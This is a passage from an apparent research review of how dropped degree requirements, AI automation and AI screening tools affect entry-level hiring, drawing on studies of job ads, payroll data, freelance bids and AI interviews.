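Graduates made up between 52% and 57% of hires in the roles that dropped the degree requirement throughout the period, so over 40% of these hires had no degree even before the change. A few may have left a degree off their online profile, and some firms may have advertised the same role both with and without the requirement. Even so, many managers must have been ignoring the requirement in their own advertisements.

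Hiring may have changed little because managers went on choosing graduates after the requirement was dropped, or because the new advertisement only described what managers were already doing. The first explanation would mean the policy failed, and the second that it had less to achieve than its supporters thought. Sigelman and colleagues emphasise the first, but they also found that firms whose hiring didn't change had employed somewhat more non-graduates from the start.

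The average also conceals large differences between firms:

| Type of firm | Share of firms | After the requirement went | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | Hired 18% more people without degrees | Walmart, Apple, General Motors |
| In name only | 45% | No meaningful change | Bank of America, Amazon, Oracle |
| Backsliders | 18% | Early gains that disappeared | Nike, Uber, Delta Air Lines |

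Some of these differences may be due to chance. A firm that hires ten people a year for a role might take seven without degrees one year and four the next, with no change in policy. If researchers sort firms by their results, some will look like leaders because of a chance rise, and others will look like backsliders when a chance rise is followed by a fall. Sigelman and colleagues say that many of the leaders were smaller firms, where chance would have the most effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for an employer as large as Walmart.

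*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) examined more than 1,000 large American employers and found that most did not add a certificate to the job advertisement when they removed a degree requirement. The share of new hires who held a certificate or similar credential rose by 2 percentage points. The report was published by the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, a group that promotes hiring without degree requirements.

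Many graduates also hold certificates, so that is not a 2-point rise in hires without degrees. In the 2024 study, over 40% of the newly opened advertisements led to hiring someone without a degree, and the 3.5 points were an increase in that share. Rao and colleagues also misreport this when they say the share was below 4%.

Rao and colleagues found that firms that often asked for certificates were no more likely than others to hire people who had them. Advertised requirements for certificates, like those for degrees, therefore seem to be an unreliable guide to who gets hired. They blame hiring managers who don't know what a certificate is worth, and software with no place to record one. Managers have some reason for their doubts, since only about one credential in eight meaningfully improves its holder's pay or career, according to the same report.

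Opportunity@Work has tried to change managers' minds with a national advertising campaign against the "paper ceiling", its term for the barriers STARs face. According to Allwork.Space's *Skilled Workers Are Finally Gaining Ground* (2026), employers who knew of the paper ceiling left 62% of advertisements for roles that traditionally went to graduates open to STARs in 2025, compared with 57% for employers overall. But employers who already dislike degree requirements are probably more likely to notice the campaign. In the surveys that Heck and colleagues report, more employers recognised the advertisements after the first wave, but the share who said they had removed or begun to remove degree requirements stayed at about 77%.

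### How the new recruits got on

There is much less evidence on how well people hired without a degree performed. In *Hidden Workers*, companies that deliberately hired from the excluded group said these recruits did better than their colleagues on six measures, including productivity, quality of work and attendance, and reported fewer staff shortages (Lewis Silkin, *Hidden Workers*, 2021). These are the opinions of employers who had chosen the policy and may have given the recruits extra support. Accenture, the consultancy that published the study with Harvard, also paid Fuller as a member of one of its programmes.

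In 2015, the British accountancy firm EY stopped rejecting applicants for trainee jobs because of low school or university grades, after it found no evidence in its own records that success at university was linked to success in later professional exams. But EY had previously hired only people with good grades, and that narrow range of grades could have hidden a real link. The policy also concerned applicants' grades, not whether they had been to university, so it is a weak guide to what happens when an employer drops the degree requirement itself.

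The firmest figures are on retention. In the roles Sigelman and colleagues studied, 58% of the recruits without degrees were still with the firm after two years, compared with 48% of the graduates. Rao and colleagues quote this as "20% higher retention", which expresses the 10-point difference as a proportion of the graduates' 48%.

Lower turnover saves an employer money, but it doesn't show that the people who stayed were better at the job. Sigelman and colleagues estimate from salary websites and job advertisements that recruits without degrees gained about 25% in pay, or $12,400 a year, when they moved into these roles. People who have just had a large raise, and who would run into degree requirements elsewhere, have good reason to stay. If other employers also dropped their requirements, these workers would have more places to go, and the difference in turnover might shrink.

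The retention figure also covers everyone without a degree whom the firms hired into these roles. Of every 100 people hired, about 3.5 were workers without degrees who got in because the firms dropped the requirement, and more than 40 were workers without degrees who would have got in anyway. The additional recruits are fewer than one in ten of the workers the figure covers, so a firm can't learn much from it about how they will perform.

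## Whether automating junior tasks raises or lowers the entry bar

Automation can make a job harder or easier to enter, depending on which tasks it removes. If AI does only the simple tasks, employers may ask more of recruits, as the human-capital view predicts. If it does the difficult ones, people employers would once have turned away may be able to do the rest.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) tested this idea on four decades of American jobs. They assume that anyone who can do a task can also do easier ones, and that each worker in an occupation does all of its tasks that haven't been automated. Under these assumptions, automating the expert tasks lets more people in and lowers pay, while automating the simple tasks leaves work that fewer people can do and raises pay.

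### Two kinds of clerk

Computers took over many routine tasks of accounting and inventory clerks after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, one of the simpler parts of their job, but still handled the problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, such as computing prices, but still counted, weighed and stocked goods.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
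|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their numbers almost tripled. A forecast based only on how many tasks computers could do would have predicted the same outcome for both jobs.

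Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and used the wording of each description to judge how much expertise the task required. They counted uncommon words that belong mainly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as a sign of expertise.

They acknowledge another possible reason why there are fewer accounting clerks. Software may have made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them, however many people were qualified. Average pay could also have risen because firms kept their better-paid clerks.

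The theory also needs an extra step before it applies to beginners. Take an invented job with three tasks, rated 2, 4 and 9 for difficulty:

| What machines do | Tasks left | Average difficulty | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 9 |
| The simplest task | 4, 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| The hardest task | 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |

Automating the hardest task in a job opens it to anyone who can do the remaining tasks. Automating the simplest task raises the average difficulty of the work, but anyone who could already do the whole job still can. It does shut out people who could do only the simplest task, whom employers used to hire because they would learn the rest. Autor and Thompson assume that every worker does every task, so they leave out these trainees, who fill many entry-level jobs.

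### The argument that AI lowers the bar

In 2024 Autor argued that AI could let many more people do work now reserved for highly trained experts. One of his examples was the nurse practitioner, an American nurse who can diagnose and prescribe, which once only doctors could do. But nurse practitioners need a master's degree, so letting them do some of doctors' work did little for people without degrees.

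Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when wider access lets more workers qualify for a job, the newly qualified workers tend to bring wages down. They also expect AI to raise the barriers to some elite occupations while lowering them elsewhere.

Two economic models suggest that AI could lower the entry bar. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI can reduce the expertise an occupation requires and so enlarge the pool of people who could enter it. Pay then depends on whether the gain in productivity outweighs the effect of workers becoming less scarce. In Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026), AI narrows wage inequality whether it progresses slowly or rapidly, mainly because it simplifies tasks, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could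 not get before.

Both models use ratings of the skill that tasks require to estimate who could do a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger took some of their ratings from a language model. A degree requirement would still exclude many of the people who could do the job.

Experiments also suggest that AI helps beginners most. In one study of customer support, AI assistance raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. This seems to imply that firms should want more beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, a study they revised in May 2026, explain why firms might want fewer. They separate three effects, which an invented firm can illustrate. It has ten junior tasks, needs a fixed amount of each, and employs one junior per task:

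- **Displacement:** AI takes over three of the tasks, which leaves work for 7 juniors.
- **Productivity:** AI makes juniors 25% more productive at the other seven, so the firm needs 7 ÷ 1.25 = 5.6 juniors.
- **Reallocation:** with AI's help, juniors take over one task from senior staff, which brings the number to 6.6.

The firm employs a third fewer juniors, although each remaining one is more productive. Only reallocation increases the demand for juniors. It gives beginners expert work, which is the effect Autor hoped for.

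Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 American firms. They used a language model to match each advertisement to a standard list of tasks, and compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. The tasks that AI can do most easily became less common in the adopters' junior advertisements. A task's share of those advertisements fell by about 4% more than at other firms for each standard deviation of the task's exposure to AI, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Senior advertisements showed no such decline.

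Tasks that had mostly belonged to senior staff did not become more common in advertisements for junior jobs. The data end in April 2025, and better AI may since have helped juniors take on harder work. But in the first two years, juniors seem to have lost simple tasks without gaining expert ones.

### Software advertisements after ChatGPT

Software development is a natural place to look for a higher entry bar, because AI could write code early on and junior developers did much of the routine coding. Westby and colleagues collected 5.7 million US advertisements for software developers from January 2019 to March 2025. They classed advertisements asking for three years of experience or less as junior, and those asking for four or more as senior.

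The main estimate uses 575,397 of these advertisements, from about a year either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is a difference-in-differences estimate, with senior advertisements as the comparison group. Junior advertisements fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones. Senior advertisements also fell, so the total fall in junior ones was larger. If senior advertisements dropped from 1,000 to 600, for example, the same percentage decline would take junior ones from 500 to 300, and a further 14% would take them to 258.

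Westby and colleagues made two comparisons to check whether junior technical hiring was weak everywhere. Junior advertisements fell by 11 to 13% more in software than in other computing and mathematical occupations. Among mechanical engineers, whose work AI affected less, the balance between junior and senior advertisements did not clearly change. The relative fall in junior software advertisements was about 20% at the biggest firms and 13% elsewhere.

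The main estimate leaves out advertisements that don't mention experience, which are more than a third of the total. Westby and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the skills, pay and other details whether each of these was for a junior or senior post. The model was right 74% of the time when they tested it on advertisements that did state a requirement. Including its predictions produced a similar shift towards senior posts.

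### More years under the same job title

Average required experience in software advertisements rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Employers might have advertised more senior job titles, or asked for more experience under the same titles. To separate these, Westby and colleagues changed one thing at a time. An invented example with two titles shows how:

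| Title | Share before | Years before | Share after | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% | 4 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Lead engineer | 40% | 8 | 50% | 8 |

The average rises from 5.6 to 6.25 years, an increase of 0.65. Two calculations show where it comes from:

- **Same mix of titles, new requirements:** 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.9, an increase of 0.3.
- **New mix of titles, same requirements:** 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, an increase of 0.4.

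The two parts add up to 0.7, which is 0.05 too much, because the title whose requirement rose also became less common. In the real data, nearly all of the increase came from higher requirements within titles, which contributed about 0.35 years, while the change in the mix of titles contributed 0.01.

The rise in requirements within job titles does not quite prove that employers asked more of the same recruits. "Software engineer" can describe a first job or a post for someone with ten years' experience. If a firm stops advertising its beginner posts under that title and changes nothing else, the average requirement for the title goes up. The rise within titles and the fall in junior advertisements may therefore largely reflect the same change.

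A breakdown of the advertisements in the study's main sample raises another doubt:

| What the advertisement asked for | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of experience or less | 20.2% | 14.5% |
| Four years or more | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| No experience listed | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| No education level listed | 41.8% | 41.9% |

The share of advertisements asking for three years of experience or less fell by 5.6 percentage points, after rounding. The share asking for four years or more rose by only 1.3 points, while the share listing no experience requirement rose by 4.3. When an employer deletes "two years' experience" from an advertisement, the average requirement rises because a low number has been removed, even though the employer isn't asking for anything more.

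Westby and colleagues suspect that some employers stated no experience requirement but still screened for experience. Their model supports this, because it classed a growing share of advertisements without a stated requirement as senior after ChatGPT's release. But the model is wrong a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence of what employers privately wanted. Openly junior posts did become scarcer, even among advertisements by the same employer for the same job title in the same area. The share of these asking for three years' experience or less fell from 21.7% to 14.7%. It is less certain whether employers raised the bar for the posts that remained.

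### Degrees and AI skills

The same table shows that degree requirements hardly changed. But they had little room to rise, because about 95% of the software advertisements that named an education level in October 2022 already asked for at least a bachelor's degree. The result suggests that experience, not education, became the tighter limit in software. It can't show what would happen in clerical work, where far fewer employers ask for a degree and AI could still lead more of them to do so.

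Knowing how to build AI systems did not protect beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the share of software advertisements asking for skills in AI or machine learning rose from 10.5% to 13.1%. Yet the monthly number of junior advertisements asking for these skills fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while the number of senior ones fell only 9%. (Westby and colleagues give the junior fall as 86%, which does not match their counts.) The skills counted are ones such as machine learning and speech recognition, so the figures are weak evidence about the value of using a chatbot well.

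Westby and colleagues also report that the remaining junior posts shifted towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail. They compared the junior share of advertisements mentioning each skill in November 2023 with a forecast from the previous year's trend. Junior posts made up 16.7% of the advertisements that asked for problem solving, against a forecast of 13.1%, and 25.2% of those that asked for attention to detail, against a forecast of 23.2%.

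The much larger gap for communication, 20.9% against a forecast of zero, is unreliable because the forecast extended one year of decline in a straight line until it reached zero. Junior advertisements were never likely to stop mentioning interpersonal communication altogether. The shift towards general skills is plausible and fits the idea that AI took over routine coding, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that junior advertisements declined.

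### Young workers on company payrolls

Job advertisements don't show how many people firms hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers, and in August 2026 they extended the data to June 2026. They sorted occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much their tasks overlap with what AI can do. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations had fallen behind.

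Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people in exposed jobs who lost them. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people.

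The revision also helps explain why experience might protect workers better than education. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, distinguishes codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice and mentoring. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose for experienced workers in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

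Language models learn from text, so they should be best at knowledge that people write down, which includes much of what colleges teach. That would give employers another reason to ask for experience, even though years of experience predict performance poorly. Graduates and non-graduates starting their careers would both lack that experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weak market for young graduates in general. Some of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Chandar, one of those colleagues, had earlier found no systematic difference in national survey data between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

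### Which graduates lost most

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied firms instead of occupations, using the online career histories of about 65 million workers at 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for "integrators", people hired to build the technology into the firm's work, and found 10,433 such firms.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. Six quarters later it was about 9% lower than at other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

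Firms cut junior numbers by hiring less rather than dismissing people. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a fall of about 80%. That percentage seems much too high, because it is based on an average of 5.1 junior hires that appears to cover all the firms in the study, and adopters are much larger than the rest. According to the study's other figures, a typical adopter hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall is closer to 25%.

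The study also compared juniors by university, using a language model to rate each institution from 1 (the Ivy League and its equals) to 5 (colleges with minimal selection or no accreditation). Employment fell most for juniors from the middle tier (strong national and regional universities) and least for those from the top and bottom tiers.

Exposure to AI explains part of this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average exposure of junior jobs was 0.52 for people from the top tier, 0.43 for the middle and 0.39 for the bottom. Lower exposure could have limited losses among people from the bottom tier, but it can't explain why people from the top tier, whose jobs were the most exposed, lost less than those from the middle. Perhaps firms kept hiring from the most selective universities because they expected those recruits to become good senior staff.

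The pattern doesn't fit a simple forecast from the signalling view, which is that graduates of unselective colleges would lose most as AI made coursework a poorer test of ability. But it is too early to reject that forecast, because most of the juniors in the data had finished college before students could use AI for their essays. The comparison also doesn't show whether a degree helped, because it leaves out people whose latest recorded education was high school.

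### Was it AI?

Junior employment could have fallen even without AI, because ChatGPT appeared as a hiring boom was ending. Technology firms had recruited heavily during the pandemic, and American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. A firm that needs to save money can stop hiring beginners more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff.

This explanation probably accounts for some of the fall in software advertisements, since the study's main comparison covers only the year after ChatGPT's release. Comparing software with mechanical engineering does little to test this explanation, because mechanical engineers' employers had no similar boom. Other computing occupations provide a better test, and junior advertisements fell less in those occupations.

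The payroll results are harder to explain this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and that the later decline took them below it. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that interest rates affect overall employment, but argue that they do not explain well a fall concentrated among beginners.

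Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the AI adopters in their study had not reacted more strongly than other firms to surprises in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. That is reassuring, but those surprises were small compared with the rate increases of 2022 and 2023.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI replaced junior workers. Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when firms could hardly have reorganised their work. Before 2023, only about 30 of these firms a month advertised for an integrator for the first time, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 had done so by the end of 2022.

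Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. If a firm thinks it will need fewer juniors in two years, stopping hiring now is cheaper than laying people off later. IBM's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for jobs that AI could replace. Mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023.

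But another of the study's results doesn't fit this explanation well. Junior employment was flat before a firm's first integrator advertisement, began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. If many firms had cut hiring in anticipation, some of the fall should have come before the advertisement. The timing is therefore good evidence that adoption itself matters. However, firms may have begun using AI well before or after they advertised, and the study has no direct test of what managers expected.

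If firms cut junior hiring only because they overestimated AI, hiring should recover once they notice the mistake. By June 2026 it had not recovered, and the gap in the payroll data was still growing.

Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked large surveys of Danish workers' AI use to employment records. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that this study showed no effect on earnings or hours, although workers had adopted AI rapidly. This seriously challenges any claim that AI had already transformed work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that firms hired fewer beginners, because people who are not hired do not appear as employees with lower pay or shorter hours.

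Swedish records show that since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on economics, reports that almost all of this came from reduced hiring. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, which gives young workers little protection. Even so, the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the change in hiring.

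### A higher bar or fewer openings

Pay is one way to tell whether employers are asking more of beginners or simply want fewer of them. Autor and Thompson argue that when an occupation comes to need more expertise, it employs fewer people and pays them more, and that the reverse happens when it needs less. Neither pattern fits young Americans in AI-exposed occupations so far. Their employment has fallen, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no corresponding change in base pay.

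This looks more like a fall in demand for beginners than a rise in what the job requires. The evidence is not conclusive, because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and salaries can take years to adjust (Autor and Thompson's evidence covers nearly 40 years). The difference matters to applicants because a beginner can try to meet a higher bar by learning more before applying. If employers have instead cut junior posts, extra preparation may help one applicant get ahead of another, but it won't create more places.

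## How AI changes what employers can learn about applicants

Anyone applying for an entry-level job can now use AI to produce an application that looks carefully written for it, so a good letter no longer shows who put effort into it. But employers can also use AI to interview or test every applicant, which used to be too expensive for all but a few finalists. The first change could make employers rely more on degrees, and the second could give them a better way to do the initial screening.

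### What a tailored proposal used to show

The best evidence on written applications comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers around the world bid with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024.

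To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it, with a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four concerned general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. The marks combine as follows:

score = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks)

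Tailoring marks count double, and the fraction keeps the score between 0 and 18. A proposal that gets 1 on each tailoring question and 2 on each general question scores 11.6. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer got zero on every tailoring question.

Before ChatGPT, proposals scored 5.2 on average. Freelancers who spent longer between opening the advertisement and submitting a bid scored higher, although the average time was only a minute and a half. A score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to prefer high scorers, who more often finished the job with a five-star rating, largely because they worked harder. The proposals therefore worked like education in Spence's model, as evidence of something employers couldn't see.

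In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 on average, and those that freelancers spent longest on scored lower. By spring 2024, the value of a score one standard deviation higher had fallen from $26 to $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well. The time spent on an application still predicted this, but employers can't observe it.

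Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT, based on Spence's, to estimate who would be hired if proposals revealed nothing. Employers would then have to judge only by price and visible facts such as ratings and country. In this scenario, freelancers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when price mattered more.

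These figures come from a simulation that infers ability from how people bid. The simulation also removes the signal from proposals completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Employers in the model lost almost nothing, because a 5% fall in average pay made up for the weaker hires. An employer that offers every trainee the same salary wouldn't get that saving, so it would have more reason to look for another signal.

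### Employers turned to work histories

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around the launch of the same tool in more detail, using 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job advertisement. Only freelancers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so they could be compared with freelancers who had no access. Access made letters more tailored, especially those of freelancers who had previously written generic ones. Freelancers submitted over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button to generate them.

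Before the tool's launch, a letter that scored 0.1 higher for tailoring had a 0.37 percentage point better chance of a callback, which on this site means a private message from the employer. After the launch, that advantage fell by 52%, to 0.18 points, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Even for letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36%, so applicants who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

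Employers instead gave more weight to reputation scores, which summarise a freelancer's past work and reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, but the link between reputation and final offers hardly changed. Cui and colleagues found no change over about five months in pay or in the share of jobs filled or completed.

That seems to conflict with the lower pay in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, possibly because freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of letters and employers could still consult reviews. Over the longer period Galdin and Silbert studied, the average winning bid did fall about 5%, from $113 to $108. But the number of applications per job also doubled, and the extra competition alone could have lowered prices.

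### Applicants with no history

In freelance bidding, as in ordinary hiring, employers receive many written applications, use them to judge people they have never met, and talk to a few. But a coding job on the site usually takes hours or days, so a bad choice does little harm, and employers can read reviews of an applicant's earlier work. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss of information could do more harm where applicants lack such a record, such as first-time job seekers.

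Newcomers were at a disadvantage even on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would pay as much as $87 more for a freelancer with the best reputation than for one never hired on the site. Even freelancers with poor reputations had a slight advantage over newcomers. If letters lose their value, beginners lose one of the few ways to make up for having no record.

An employer that hires only beginners can't turn to work histories, and a degree is one of the few facts it can check. It might therefore rely more on degrees, but this is an inference, since neither study looked at education. Cover letters may also have mattered less in ordinary hiring to begin with, because software often rejects applicants without a degree before anyone reads their letters. Losing the letter as a source of information changes little for employers that screen this way.

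### Interviewing every applicant

The largest trial of AI interviews took place in the Philippines, where a recruitment firm was hiring for entry-level customer-service jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with the firm on 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. Applicants who passed an initial screen were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. The main comparison is between the two groups given no choice, which together account for 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems.

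The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. All applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. The firm offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews than people.

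Much of the gain in starts and retention reflects the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. Recruiters might have made more offers only because they were more lenient with applicants interviewed by AI. They gave these applicants higher marks, mostly by moving them from low to medium, and may have been harsher on the others because they had conducted those interviews themselves. But if leniency were the whole explanation, the additional recruits should have done worse. They stayed at least as long, and in the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

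The AI's interviews covered slightly more topics on average. About 42% of them met the study's standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of those conducted by people. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

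This is good evidence that, for one kind of job in one country, AI can conduct a first interview at least as well as a recruiter. It is only indirect evidence about degrees, because the experiment compared AI interviews with recruiters' interviews, not with a degree requirement. It is relevant because an employer can now interview thousands of people without using thousands of hours of recruiters' time.

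### What an interview adds to a résumé

Two trials on the recruitment platform micro1 came closer to comparing an interview with the information an employer usually has. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) covered four technical jobs and 1,108 applicants who had completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. Others also saw the AI's report on the applicant's skills. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

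Because there were only 140 finalists, the 17.5-point difference is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. In the second trial, 34,493 people applied for one junior programming job, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. In the group with AI interviews, 19 finalists passed, compared with 12 in the group without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passing an interview also isn't the same as doing the job well. Two of the researchers worked for the platform.

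The trials do show why an employer might want something besides a résumé. In the second trial, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required programming skill they couldn't demonstrate at all. An independent developer who checked a sample of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings.

Information from the AI interview was most useful for junior applicants. Aka and colleagues used the platform's past records to predict who would pass a final interview. When they compared a junior applicant who passed with one who failed, predictions from ordinary information ranked the two correctly 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more senior jobs, it raised accuracy from 78% to 86%. When the researchers in the second trial ranked applicants by interview instead of résumé, the people who gained most had an average of 2.7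 years of experience, compared with 5.6 years for those who lost most.

But a test can add other requirements. To earn the platform's pass mark for this junior job, applicants needed good ratings for their skills and at least two years of relevant experience. Only 287 of the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview earned it. Recruiters could choose others, but they concentrated on those who had passed. A self-taught programmer who was just starting out would not need a degree here but could still fail for lack of experience.

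### Who drops out

An employer can interview everyone only if applicants agree to take part. In both micro1 trials, about three-quarters of the people invited didn't complete the interview. In the second trial, the employer saved time largely because the applicants who did complete it spent a combined 3,200 to 4,300 hours or so on interviews, for 35 places in the final round.

Dropping out might not matter if it removed only people with little interest in the job. Five months later, 21% of applicants who had failed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it. Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that those who finished were searching harder for work. Applicants with a bachelor's degree were only about 3 percentage points less likely to drop out, so the interview did little to change the mix of graduates and others.

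Good applicants also drop out, however. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Some had to record answers to set questions without an interviewer, and 40% did. Among those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. The gap was just as large among graduates, at 41% versus 87%. Live online interviews with a person retained 68%, though only 94 people were invited to one.

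The recorded interview deterred applicants more than the AI did. Telling people that AI rather than a recruiter would judge their answers lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The AI's scores also predicted how applicants were doing a year later at least twice as well as scores from recruiters or a résumé-scoring tool. The outcomes measured were getting a new job, moving from unemployment into work, and holding a senior post. These reflect whether somebody hired the applicant, but not how well the applicant worked.

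In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants offered a choice between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering a choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than when the firm assigns the interviewer.

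### How language models judge résumés

Many employers use AI to rank résumés. Unlike software that only checks for a degree, a language model can in principle judge whether other experience could substitute for one. But when *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested models on résumés constructed so that one applicant was clearly better qualified, many couldn't consistently pick that applicant. They also didn't reliably decline to choose when two applicants were equally qualified.

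Models may also penalize a lack of experience more than a lack of education. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced, score freelancers' profiles that varied in education, skills and experience, among other things. Having less experience than the job required lowered the score by 2.25 points, the largest penalty for any characteristic. Having more than required added only 0.07. If employers' tools score applicants this way, an experience requirement that a sympathetic manager might have overlooked becomes a serious obstacle for beginners, even though years of experience predict performance poorly.

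The evidence on prestige is older and less direct. *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024) compared LinkedIn data with the universities that models assigned to imaginary professionals. ChatGPT 3.5 assigned Stanford to about 42% of them, when the true share was 2.5%. Gemini assigned it to 9%. A model that associates success with Stanford might favour Stanford graduates when ranking résumés, but the study didn't test that.

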